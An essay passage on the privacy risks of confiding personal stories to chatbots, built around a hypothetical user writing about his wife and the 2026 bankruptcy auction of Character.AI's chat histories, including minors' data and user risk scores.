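Martin's wife hasn't agreed to appear in his stories. He may have told the chatbot about her drinking, her miscarriage or the man she met at work, and calling her "the wife" won't hide her from anyone who knows them. Memoirists have always faced this problem, but Martin's chats, unlike a paper diary, are stored on a company's computers. The chatbot can suggest leaving out names and details the story doesn't need, and it can raise the subject again if he plans to publish.

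Chats in which users describe their pain can be put up for sale. The companion service Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. Forty-two attorneys general objected in November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told characters posing as therapists about subjects such as self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes Maryland's attorney general as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

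The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on. Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the chats move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. That answers part of the objection about children. The announcement includes the buyer's general commitment to high privacy standards but does not mention deletion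 requests. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

Many users probably want to keep their histories, which they would have lost if the service had closed. But the people they wrote about have no account to delete. If Martin had written his stories there, the new owner would also receive what he wrote about his wife's miscarriage.

The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. This is a problem for people who want chatbots to notice distress, because a system can't remember Martin's eight evenings without storing something about them. A developer could limit the harm by letting the chatbot use his past chats without attaching a lasting label to his account, and by deleting old chats unless he chooses to keep them. The Virginia Tech Department of English faced a milder version of this conflict when it told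 teachers to take notes on their meetings with a worrying student and share them with colleagues, but also to keep everything confidential.

A chatbot should therefore never tell Martin that a story will stay between the two of them. It doesn't control where the text goes, and the company that made the promise may no longer own the chats when he wants them deleted.
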